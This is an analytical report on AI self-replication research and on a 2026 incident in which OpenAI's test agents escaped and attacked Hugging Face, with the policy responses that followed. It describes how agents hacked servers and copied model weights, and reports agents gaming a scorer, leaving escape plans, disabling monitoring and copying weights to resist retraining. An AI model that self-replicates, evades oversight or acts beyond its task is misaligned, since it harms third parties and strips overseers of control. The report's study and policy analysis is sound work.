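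At the end of 2024, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two open-weight models had made running copies of themselves, one in 50% of trials and the other in 90%. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, a critique of the study, found gaps in its statistics and noted that the copies went onto a separate filesystem. The team later tested 32 AI systems and found that 11 could copy themselves when told to. One of the 11 had only 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) and could run on a personal computer. The models already had access to the place they copied to, so the tests measured whether they could install a copy, not whether they could break in.

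In 2025, Black, Stickland and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) split self-replication into 86 smaller tasks, which covered obtaining money and computing power, getting a model's files out of the system that holds them, installing them elsewhere and keeping the copy running there. The five leading models they tested could do many of the tasks but did not yet pose a credible threat of replicating.

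### Palisade's break-in test

In May 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, by Air, Volkov and colleagues at the non-profit Palisade Research, added hacking to tests of self-replication. The AI agents started on one server and had to take over a second through a website with a security flaw, copy an AI model onto it and start the model there. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

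| Model | Runs, excluding refusals | Took control of the server | Working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 36 | 2 (6%) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 37 | 6 (16%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 35 | 29 (81%) |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 48 | 28 | 16 (33%) |

The rise from 6% to 81% took nine months, measured by the models' release dates. It happened only because the models got better at installation, since even the oldest Claude model in the table took control of the server every time. The servers were easy targets, so the test shows little about progress in hacking.

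The researchers gave the Claude models an open-weight Qwen model to copy, because Claude's own files sit on computers controlled by Anthropic, the company that makes it. The 81% therefore measures how well Claude can spread another model, not how well it could escape from those computers. Qwen3.6-27B, however, copied its own files. In one demonstration, it started on a server in Canada with a single instruction and spread to servers in the United States, Finland and India, one after another, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Each new copy carried out the next attack, using a different flaw.

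### The Toronto worm

Guan and colleagues, led from the University of Toronto, came closer to simulating an outbreak. They built a worm around a 2025 open-weight model that needs only one graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most AI models. They released the worm into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, office computers and connected devices. Every machine had at least one known weakness, such as an unpatched flaw or a default password. They ran the week-long experiment 15 times.

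On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 weaknesses, took full control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4. It also read published information about flaws that became public after the model's training ended, and used those flaws to gain full control in 41 of 67 attempts on three machines. An owner who takes weeks to install a patch would have little protection against a worm that can exploit a flaw within days of its announcement.

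Import AI (2026), a newsletter by the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, puts the success rate of a complete attack at about 37%. The worm made up for failed attacks by trying again, often from a different machine and with a different plan. If each attempt had an independent 37% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 75% after three attempts (1 − 0.63³) and 90% after five. Yet nearly 13 machines on average stayed uninfected for the whole week, so some were probably much harder targets than others.

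In the main runs, the copies shared a pool of GPUs that the researchers provided, so the worm copied its program but not its model. The researchers tested the full process, including copying the model, separately, and it worked in 22 of 32 attempts. They wrote software to handle most of the copying because the model kept making mistakes when it tried to do this alone. Much of the worm's success therefore came from skilled human engineering, which a criminal would have to reproduce. The researchers withheld the details that would make this easier.

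### Television boxes instead of data centres

Few machines on the internet have a suitable GPU. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, an Anthropic report from October 2026, Zhou and Freeman (2026) investigated whether an AI worm could run without one. They split a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 Android television boxes, which cost about $55 each. The model worked, but very slowly. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) gives its speed as 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. At that rate, a 500-token answer would take about 21 minutes.

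In another test, a 9-billion-parameter model got AI software running on eight of nine types of hardware. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports that success at this task rose from 45% to as much as 84%, without any retraining, when small models left notes for later copies.

The researchers then tried the whole sequence on eight simulated Android devices. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. Smaller models could do many of the steps but not the whole sequence. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 on this test by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. Even that would fall short of a working worm, because the simulated devices required no password. Saxton quotes the researchers' conclusion: "We don't yet have a full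 rogue replicator".

Saxton also tried a much smaller model, with 1 billion parameters, on a cheap home computer that controls some lights. The model had a list of three devices it could use, but it tried to switch on a garage light that did not exist.

A worm running on such hardware would spread much more slowly than Slammer, which infected nearly every vulnerable machine within ten minutes. Red Code's *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026) gives Anthropic's estimate that preparing a device would take at least 28 hours. Zhou and Freeman expect the number of infected devices to double every few days. If it doubled every three days, one infected device would become a million after about 20 doublings, or two months. That would be plenty of time to respond if somebody noticed, but Mirai grew for a month before the first reports of it appeared.

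### Ability is not inclination

In the Palisade, Toronto and Anthropic experiments, people instructed the AI to spread. The results therefore show what models can do when instructed, but provide very little evidence about whether a model would start spreading unprompted.

The evidence on whether models are inclined to replicate is mixed. According to Air and colleagues, AISI saw no spontaneous attempts at replication in its tests, although success on its replication tasks rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. Models did try when researchers gave them a reason. In one study, more than half the models tried to replicate when they controlled a group of machines and were under pressure to keep a service running. In another, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents that said its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. It then tried to copy its own files elsewhere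 in 35–80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that training. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* reports a further case from Anthropic's tests of how agents interact, but self-replicating malware need not contain an AI model, so this is weaker evidence that an agent would spread itself.

An incident could also start without the AI having any inclination to escape. In 2026, Anthropic's models broke into real systems during security tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a partner had left the test connected to the internet. The models treated real systems as part of the exercise. If the exercise had been to replicate, it might have caused a self-replicating AI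 incident that nobody intended, rather like the Morris worm.

### What the sceptics say

Critics mostly accept that the experiments happened as described, but doubt that the results apply much to real networks. Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, wrote on X that Anthropic's test was "engineered to succeed" and still did not support its headline. He pointed out that the researchers' own software launched the AI programs and that they had left the target machines open. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats the Toronto experiment as stronger evidence of adaptation than of stealth. The worm did not try to hide, and nothing on the network was monitoring for it.

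Experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* said that moving hundreds of gigabytes through a company's network should attract attention, and that the strongest models need far more computing power than most victims have. This is a good reason to doubt that a leading company's best model could run on hacked machines today. The objection is weaker for smaller models, since the Toronto model fitted on one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory.

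The Toronto network was also unrealistic because every machine on it was vulnerable. Suppose that only one machine in ten had a weakness the worm could use, and that 37% of attacks on those machines succeeded. An attack on a randomly chosen machine would then succeed 3.7% of the time, so each copy would have to attack about 27 machines, on average, to produce one more. Each attack took hundreds of queries to the model. If defenders removed the average copy before it made 27 attempts, the worm would die out. A worm could improve its odds by skipping machines that looked well protected, but defenders would still not have to catch every copy.

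Air and colleagues acknowledge that their target websites stored passwords in places where real websites rarely do, and that the agent knew which server to attack. They think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would probably be finding reachable, vulnerable servers with GPUs. Still, the security weaknesses used in these tests are common. Three months after Microsoft released the patch for the flaw Conficker used, nearly a third of Windows computers still lacked it, and even after WannaCry, hospitals took 18 weeks to deal with BlueKeep. The experiments make it unwise to rule out a successful AI worm when planning, although they do not show that one would succeed on today's internet.

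### GovAI's survey of experts

AI could also cause a worm outbreak by helping a person write an ordinary worm. Halstead and Righetti surveyed cybersecurity experts and forecasters with strong track records about this danger between July 2025 and January 2026. They focused on "elite exploits", their term for tools like EternalBlue that take over widely used software without any action by the user. They consider these by far the hardest part of a destructive worm to make.

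Survey respondents compared two versions of 2026. In the first, AI had stopped improving. In the second, a quarter of moderately skilled hackers could use AI to develop an elite exploit alone in three months of full-time work, and anyone could download the model without safeguards. The median estimate of the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage was roughly three times as high in the second version. Median expected damage from all such worms was two to five times as high, and reached tens of billions of dollars a year.

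Only 17 to 21 people answered each round, so these figures give a rough sense of scale at best. The median expert and the median forecaster both thought that safeguards on models would reduce the risk, as would giving defenders a four-month head start before a model's public release. But respondents differed widely on how much these measures would help, and several doubted that four months was enough.

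The median expert surveyed expected AI to give hackers this much help in 2031, and the median forecaster in 2029. When they answered, leading models were good at finding flaws but poor at turning them into working attacks. In 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos was far better at producing working attacks, and Halstead and Righetti now call both forecasts conservative. They do not think their threshold has been met, because nobody has publicly released a version of Mythos without strong safeguards, but they cannot rule out that such a version would meet it.

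According to Fei, the security firm Calif has already reported this kind of help. It said that, with AI's help, its researchers took about a week to build a worm that could hijack WeChat accounts through unanswered calls. A larger team would previously have needed months. If criminals released such a worm, the public might well call it an AI attack, although no AI system would be spreading.

### How an AI worm differs from an ordinary one

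An AI worm does not need to carry its own model. *Personality self-replicators*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, describes agents that consist of a few text files and rely on a model hosted elsewhere. The essay predicts that early versions will use leading commercial models.

| | Ordinary worm | AI worm carrying an open-weight model | AI worm calling a commercial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one patch stop it? | Often, on machines that have the patch | No, it can try other weaknesses | No, it can try other weaknesses |
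| Who supplies the computing power? | Victims, but it needs little | Victims with suitable hardware | The AI company |
| Can a developer switch it off? | Rarely | No | Yes, if the company can identify its accounts |
| Who can be held responsible? | Its author, if police find them | Whoever released it, if police find them | Whoever released it, and perhaps the AI company |

Guan and colleagues somewhat overstate how much better patching worked against earlier worms when they write that fixing the flaws a worm exploits has been enough to interrupt its spread. Mirai exploited no programming mistake at first, and NotPetya used stolen passwords to reach patched machines. Patches would still help against an AI worm, since each closes one way in, and dividing a network into separate parts would limit how far any copy could reach. But governments could no longer simply tell the public to install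 one update, as they did after most earlier outbreaks.

Using victims' computing power makes each new infection free for the attacker. It also gives defenders signs to look for, such as a large file transfer or a processor that is suddenly busy all night.

The hardest question for legislators could be who is responsible. After an ordinary worm, they can identify the product with the flaw, even if they seldom act against its maker. An AI worm might exploit flaws in dozens of products, use an open-weight model from one company and run on a control program by an anonymous author, so no single company would be the obvious target for a new law. If the worm relied on a commercial model, legislators would focus on the company running the model, because it could have noticed the worm's traffic and stopped it.

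### Criminals and escaped models

The experiments are better evidence about a worm that criminals release than about a model that escapes from its developer. Criminals can download a model small enough to run on their victims' machines and remove its safety training. An escaping model has to get its files out of a guarded data centre, or rebuild itself some other way, and then find enough hardware to run on. These barriers are considerable for now, but Air and colleagues expect them to fall as smaller models improve.

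The two events also call for different rules. Governments can respond to criminals by pursuing them, improving the security of ordinary products, or restricting the release of capable open-weight models. An escape would be a failure at a known company, and regulators could require that company to guard its models and watch for escape attempts. California and New York already require leading AI developers to publish and follow plans for managing catastrophic risks. Such laws could help prevent an escape but would do little to stop someone from using a model that has been public for a year.

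### How companies and governments responded

As the test results worsened, leading companies loosened their commitments on replication. Anthropic's safety policy originally listed autonomous replication as a reason to impose stricter safeguards. According to Air and colleagues, a 2024 version made it a checkpoint that did not require those safeguards, and the 2026 version removed it from the thresholds for them. OpenAI moved replication to a research category, so it no longer affects whether the company releases a model. Other parts of the companies' policies may cover some of the same danger.

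Guan and colleagues in Toronto told several Canadian government bodies about their worm before publishing. They took official advice on how to disclose it without helping attackers, left out the name of the model, and are working with their university on a way to give vetted researchers the code. They handled this one dangerous project carefully. They also called for common standards for containing such experiments, with independent review, which would matter more if many laboratories started building worms.

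Fei proposed in a September 2026 opinion article that the United States and China agree to limit the use of adaptive worms against civilian systems and critical infrastructure. The article appeared two days before President Trump and President Xi were due to meet in Washington. Fei drew on the Toronto experiment and argued that both countries had an interest in such limits because WannaCry had hit them both. The agreement would not bind criminals, but a state released NotPetya, the costliest worm so far.

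During a summit in Beijing in May, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol to keep non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful AI models. Officials also considered a hotline for serious AI incidents before the September meeting. The protocol would not have affected the Toronto worm, which ran on a modest model that anyone could download. A hotline might be more useful in an outbreak, because each government could quickly tell the other that it had not released the worm and share what it knew about stopping it.

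## The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Nobody had instructed the agents to do either. The response to the attack is the best evidence so far of how governments and companies react when AI agents, rather than a worm, break into other people's computers.

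### What the agents did

The test, called ExploitGym, measures how well an AI model can break into software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so the results would show the models' full abilities. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to cheat.

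OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with each other, although OpenAI meant to keep them apart. In less than a week they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an experimental model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells. The agents mainly wanted to find out how the test's scoring worked. They had misunderstood it, and the attack did not improve their scores.

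Between July 11 and 13, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took passwords and other credentials, and downloaded four private collections of code, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributed the intrusion to an "autonomous AI agent system", but the company could not identify the model behind it. The company found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site.

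OpenAI was slow to recognise that its own agents were responsible for the attack. On July 17 it asked Hugging Face, as a worried customer, whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. An alert on OpenAI's own network started an investigation on July 19, and the company connected its agents to the attack the next day. The public learned the cause on July 21, five days after Hugging Face's announcement and eight days after the attack, when *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (Axios, 2026) and other news reports covered OpenAI's disclosure.

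OpenAI could have stopped the agents earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signals that the company missed or did not act on. In late May, one team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On June 27, staff looked into an alert from the same test and decided to let the test continue. The agents' activity caused an outage in early July, but the leaders handling it did not grasp what the earlier observations meant, and testing resumed on July 7. The people who found the Morris worm in 1988 did not know whom to tell, but the 2026 warnings were mishandled within a single company.

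During the repair, Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the work. Hugging Face used an open-weight model instead. Federal agencies' filters had caused a similar problem during the ILOVEYOU outbreak.

### Did any agent copy itself?

OpenAI's chronology of the intrusion does not mention an agent copying itself or its model to another machine, and neither do the main findings of Wijk and colleagues. The agents did install a program on Hugging Face's servers that let them send commands from outside, as a botnet's controllers do, but that program only carried out commands and was not an AI agent.

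Replication does not explain the large number of agents either. Before joining the investigation, Cotra thought one agent might have spawned several others, but *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the 1,200 agents were completely separate and that OpenAI had started all of them. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI agent goes rogue and hacks popular AI community* reports that an agent left escape plans for future models in OpenAI's systems. This is not replication, though the plans might help a later model escape.

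Of the 533 agents active on their message board once the attack was under way, more than 90% quickly joined in. Participation spread without any AI system being copied, which is a little like how Morris II spread.

The attack is the nearest real test of how governments would respond to a self-replicating AI incident, although it was not one itself. It happened on real machines whose owner had not agreed to take part, the public knew about it, and nobody died. It did much less damage than the worse worms, which probably makes the response weaker than a true outbreak would produce. But legislators could name a rich American company that was responsible, which they could seldom do after a worm, and this should have made rules for developers easier to pass.

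Cotra expects that within about six months, leading agents will be able to maintain a hidden operation inside an AI company. The investigation did not find such an operation.

### Rob Joyce's comparison with the Morris worm

Speaking on August 5 at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas, former NSA cybersecurity director Rob Joyce called the attack a "watershed moment" comparable to the Morris worm (Nextgov, *Hugging Face AI breach is 'most consequential hack' since Morris Worm*, 2026). His main concern was speed, because agents can look for weaknesses without rest while defenders still rely on people to review alerts and approve updates (Jamison, *Former NSA Cyber Leaders Warn AI Is Accelerating Offensive Cyber Operations*, 2026).

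The comparison works well in some ways. Both incidents were experiments that got out of control and did modest direct damage, so people reacted mostly to what might have happened. But Morris's program spread to thousands of machines at many institutions, whereas OpenAI's agents mainly attacked one company. Calling the attack on Hugging Face "most consequential" three weeks after it happened was also bold. WannaCry and NotPetya did billions of dollars of damage, so this attack could only be more consequential because of what follows from it.

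DARPA agreed to set up CERT twelve days after the Morris worm's release. The US government responded much more slowly in 2026, when President Trump announced a task force on AI 75 days after OpenAI's disclosure.

### What the existing rules covered

Governments had already passed three laws on advanced AI. California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow risk plans. These plans must cover models that a company uses only internally, including the risk that one gets around the company's oversight. The legislature had therefore anticipated something like this attack, but it let each developer choose its precautions.

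California's incident-reporting rules fit the attack less well. Developers must report losing control of a model to the state, but only if this causes death or injury. They must also report a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and did not occur in a test designed to provoke it. That might cover the agents' tampering with records of their work, but OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, as Wijk and colleagues found. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and the attack did far less harm than that.

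New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, has similar requirements and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. These requirements take effect on January 1, 2027, so they did not apply to this attack.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents. The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026, 20 days after the attack ended. The Act also exempts much research and testing done before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that the Act therefore doesn't apply to such tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

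Laws against hacking have a different gap. Even in the Morris case, prosecutors had to prove that Morris meant to get into other people's computers, and nobody at OpenAI seems to have meant for its agents to get into Hugging Face. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told senators that autonomous systems raise hard questions for criminal laws that depend on human intent.

A week after the disclosure, Toner (2026) wrote in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* that the attack exposed a "huge blind spot in AI policy". Toner runs a research centre at Georgetown and used to sit on OpenAI's board. The gaps in these laws support her claim. Most of the strict duties begin when a company releases a model or when somebody gets hurt, but here a company was privately testing a model it never planned to release.

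### A Senate bill that stalled in nineteen days

On July 22, Kahn and Forlini (2026) asked in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* whether the incident would finally bring about AI safety regulation. A "kill switch" bill in the House dates from the same month, but bipartisan talks in the Senate soon looked more promising.

On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill the following week. By the next day they were arguing over how far it should go, according to *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that the draft would have given developers a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but would also have overridden state AI laws. The commerce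 secretary could also have asked developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026).

The November midterm elections left Congress little time to act. On September 16, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the window for action before the elections as "essentially shut". By September 29, the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether the senators could even introduce a bill before the elections (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

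The timing fits Kingdon's warning that an election can close a policy window. The draft's power to block releases would not have applied to the model that did most of the hacking, because OpenAI did not intend to release it. The draft's duty of care might have applied, depending on whether it covered internal testing.

### Senator Hawley's hearing

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an inquiry and held a hearing on September 30 called "Rogue AI". *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined an invitation to testify. Hawley wanted developers to pay for damage their systems cause. Ohm suggested holding companies liable regardless of fault when agents injure people or damage critical infrastructure, though that might not have covered the attack on Hugging Face.

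The senators disagreed about China. Gary Peters, a Democrat, and Joni Ernst, a Republican, worried that China would gain an advantage if the United States slowed down. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, doubted that the Chinese government, which restricts its internet so tightly, would let AI agents operate uncontrolled. Another Democrat, Andy Kim, was concerned that companies may never report many incidents, so nobody knows how common they are.

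A witness from the security company Dragos described an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico. An AI system directed the attacker towards the utility's control network and quickly tried thousands of passwords. The attempt failed because the utility had replaced its default passwords, the precaution that legislators had spent years requiring after Mirai.

### Three bills in December

By December 4, Congress had three serious bills on advanced AI, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for testing advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones, though none is called a "kill switch" bill. Unlike the Senate's September draft, none would override stronger state laws.

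The SAFE AI Act comes closest to addressing the cause of the attack. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use and before release. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, such as the attack on Hugging Face. The act is the only one of the three with supporters from both parties, though it has just one Republican sponsor and is still a discussion draft.

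Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, a revised version of an earlier bill, would set no binding federal safety standards. Both bills rely on independent organisations to test models.

None of the three can move quickly. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after passage, slightly longer than California gave makers of connected devices after Mirai. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse, as the Computer Virus Eradication Act did after the Morris worm, and its sponsors would have to start again. Democrats will control the new Congress, which may help because most of these sponsors are Democrats, but President Trump could still veto a bill.

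### Agencies, courts and other governments

The White House acted without Congress. On October 4 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). Hashim and colleagues report that the task force has told leading developers to hire outside safety auditors by December 31. They also say the MONITOR Act's licensing system would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. Until Congress passes a similar law, a later president could drop that approach as easily as the Bush administration ended Project Impact.

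The president's position has shifted several times. Three weeks before announcing the task force, he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. On November 19 he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, used its existing powers. In October, it confirmed that it had demanded documents from Anthropic and OpenAI (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). The companies have to respond, but the inquiry does not create a safety standard.

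On September 29, the day before Hawley's hearing, a group called Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. It wants a court order barring the company and its agents from accessing other people's systems without permission, and is not asking for damages. OpenAI acknowledged that the attack was serious but called the lawsuit "completely without merit". An order would not apply to other developers.

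By mid-October, the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, unless the exemption for research applies.

On November 30, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", covering human oversight of AI, disclosure of incidents and independent checks (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Britain will pursue it during its G20 presidency in 2027. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles before a British AI law.

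| Date in 2026 | Response | Status in early December | Link to the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | House "kill switch" bill | Proposed | Unclear |
| September | Bipartisan Senate safety bill | Proposed, stalled by September 29 | Partial |
| September 29 | Computer-access lawsuit | Begun | Direct |
| September 30 | Hawley's hearing | Held, no law so far | Direct |
| October 4 | Presidential task force | Adopted, auditors due by December 31 | Partial |
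| October | FTC demands | Begun, and binding on the companies that receive them | Shared with other incidents |
| October to December | EU inquiries | Begun informally, formal investigations planned | Shared with other incidents |
| November | Letter from Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds | Sent, no legal force | Partial |
| November 30 | Manchester Compact | Proposed | Weak |
| December | SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER bills | Proposed | Partial |

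### What the companies changed

OpenAI made more changes than any government required, as did the company whose systems had failed in the worms of 2001 to 2004. It stopped the ExploitGym test, and on July 25 it ended all training and use of the experimental model behind most of the attack. It also cut its research systems' access to the internet, moved riskier tests to more isolated environments and extended its monitoring of models' reasoning. Staff should now pause the work if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

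Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* reports that OpenAI also slowed the development of its most advanced models while it improved its safeguards. In September it shelved a planned model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had fallen short in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). It released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

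OpenAI also took a significant step by letting outsiders investigate. Wijk and colleagues took no payment, spent six days at OpenAI and saw more than a thousand unedited records of agents' work. But OpenAI set the investigation's scope, which excluded its safeguards and its plans for fixing them, and it could remove non-public information from the report. The researchers had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes, and the researchers could not rule out that the agents had lied.

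Other developers made fewer visible changes. In late August, more than 100 companies, including Anthropic and Google, signed an open letter warning that the world had a "limited window" to prepare for more widespread AI attacks. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a more demanding proposal from METR, the evaluation group that employs two of the three outside investigators. METR wants every company to record such incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth.

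OpenAI may have less commercial reason to keep up its reforms than Microsoft had, because the worms hit Microsoft's own customers, while the agents hit another company and OpenAI says its customers lost no data or service. The reforms also have not ended the problem. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, 2026) reports that on October 20 OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring.

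### How much of this did the attack cause?

The attack clearly prompted the lawsuit, OpenAI's changes and most of Hawley's hearing. Its effect on the other responses is harder to isolate, because many similar incidents happened in 2026. Nextgov/FCW's *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* (2026) mentions a "smattering" of other accidental AI intrusions in the weeks that followed. METR documented dozens of cases of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies. The Foundation for American Innovation treats the Hugging Face attack as the latest in a growing list of escapes from test environments.

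The inquiries by the FTC and the European Commission cover Anthropic as well as OpenAI, and Anthropic's models had broken into real systems during their own tests. Some official concern also came from an OpenAI agent's breach of an Australian government health portal in June, which the government learned about only in September. Several AI researchers' resignations added to public concern during the year. A resignation can suggest that insiders distrust a company's plans, but it doesn't show outsiders a specific failure as the attack did.

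The content of the December bills is better evidence of the attack's influence than their timing. Their provisions on liability for unintended actions against third parties and on testing before internal use match what went wrong in July. But the SAFE AI Act would also let the government limit how quickly AI systems improve, and require human oversight of AI research. These clauses respond to a fear that AI will soon automate its own development, which the attack did little to confirm or refute. Burnham's compact has a similar origin, since he warned of a tipping point at which AI improves itself without human direction. The attack probably helped these proposals get attention but shaped only some of their contents.

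Ordinary hacking has also competed for officials' time. Ma (2026), in *After the 'Black October' hacking spree, another wave of cyberattacks*, reports that hackers broke into the US Air Force's main cloud computing system in November. Stanciuc (2026), in *US spy agencies hacked as Jay Clayton becomes acting cyber director*, describes a breach of a system used by the CIA. Clayton already led the AI task force when he took on the cyber role that month. The hacks could strengthen the case for rules on AI that can hack. They could also draw officials' attention away from AI, as the September 11 attacks drew it away from disaster mitigation.

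### Has attention held?

Interest in the attack has lasted longer than interest in Conficker did, partly because new information kept appearing. OpenAI revealed its role in July, gave more details at Black Hat in early August, and published its full report on August 26, the same day the outside investigation came out. The lawsuit and hearing followed five weeks later. By October 16, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Repeated attacks by Mirai and its imitators had similarly kept attention on connected devices.

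Polls suggest that the public is still worried about AI in general. In October, an AP-NORC poll found that most adults think AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC, 2026). In December, a poll for Transformer, the publication Hashim and colleagues write for, found that voters want the next president to support slowing AI down. Neither result shows how many people still think about Hugging Face, and both could reflect worries about jobs or other effects of AI. Counts of news stories and internet searches would be a better test of Downs's cycle, because people can go on disliking something long after they stop paying attention to it.

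AI was still a major subject in Congress four and a half months after the disclosure, but the attack was no longer the main story. In the week that legislators published the SAFE and MONITOR proposals, the angriest hearings were about the alleged diversion of Nvidia's AI chips to China. Hashim and colleagues expect many more hearings and subpoenas on that subject in the new year.

### Would any of it have prevented the attack?

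OpenAI's new monitoring is the measure most likely to have prevented the attack. The company says the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If staff had then stopped the test, the attack would not have happened. But staff had investigated an alert in June and let the test continue, so the new system would have helped only if they had responded differently. The 30-minute rule addresses this weakness, but OpenAI can abandon it at any time.

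Testing inside companies under the SAFE AI Act might have revealed what the agents were doing, because OpenAI's models had been misusing the company's systems since May. Compulsory outside auditors might have asked why OpenAI had not connected its earlier warnings. The FTC inquiry, the lawsuit and any European fine would mostly punish past conduct, although a large enough penalty could make every developer more careful.

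It is too early to know what will last, because the five-year mark is July 2031. The next measure due is the task force's December 31 deadline for auditors, which depends on the White House's continued interest. New York's reporting rules take effect the next day, but they became law seven months before the attack.

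## What the outbreaks changed, and how long it lasted

Each of the six outbreaks led to at least one measure that was still operating five years later, but only Mirai led to laws on how companies build their products. The table gives the answers to the four questions for all six. The first delay runs from the day the outbreak began to the day somebody adopted a measure that lasted, and the second runs from the same starting day to the day a related legal duty took effect. For the worms of 2001 to 2004, both delays start on the day Code Red first appeared.

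| Outbreak | Main measures | Binding or funded? | Addressed the cause? | Operating five years later? | Delay to first lasting measure | Delay to first binding duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris, 1988 | CERT and other response teams | Funded | In part | Yes | 12 days | Nearly 6 years, on attackers |
| ILOVEYOU, 2000 | Philippine hacking clause, Outlook update | Clause binding, update voluntary | Update yes, clause barely | Yes | 6 weeks at most | 6 weeks, on attackers |
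| Code Red to Sasser, 2001–2004 | Microsoft's security reforms | Funded by Microsoft | Mostly | Yes | 6 months | None |
| Conficker, 2008 | ICANN's emergency process | Neither | No, only the effects | Yes | 10 months | None |
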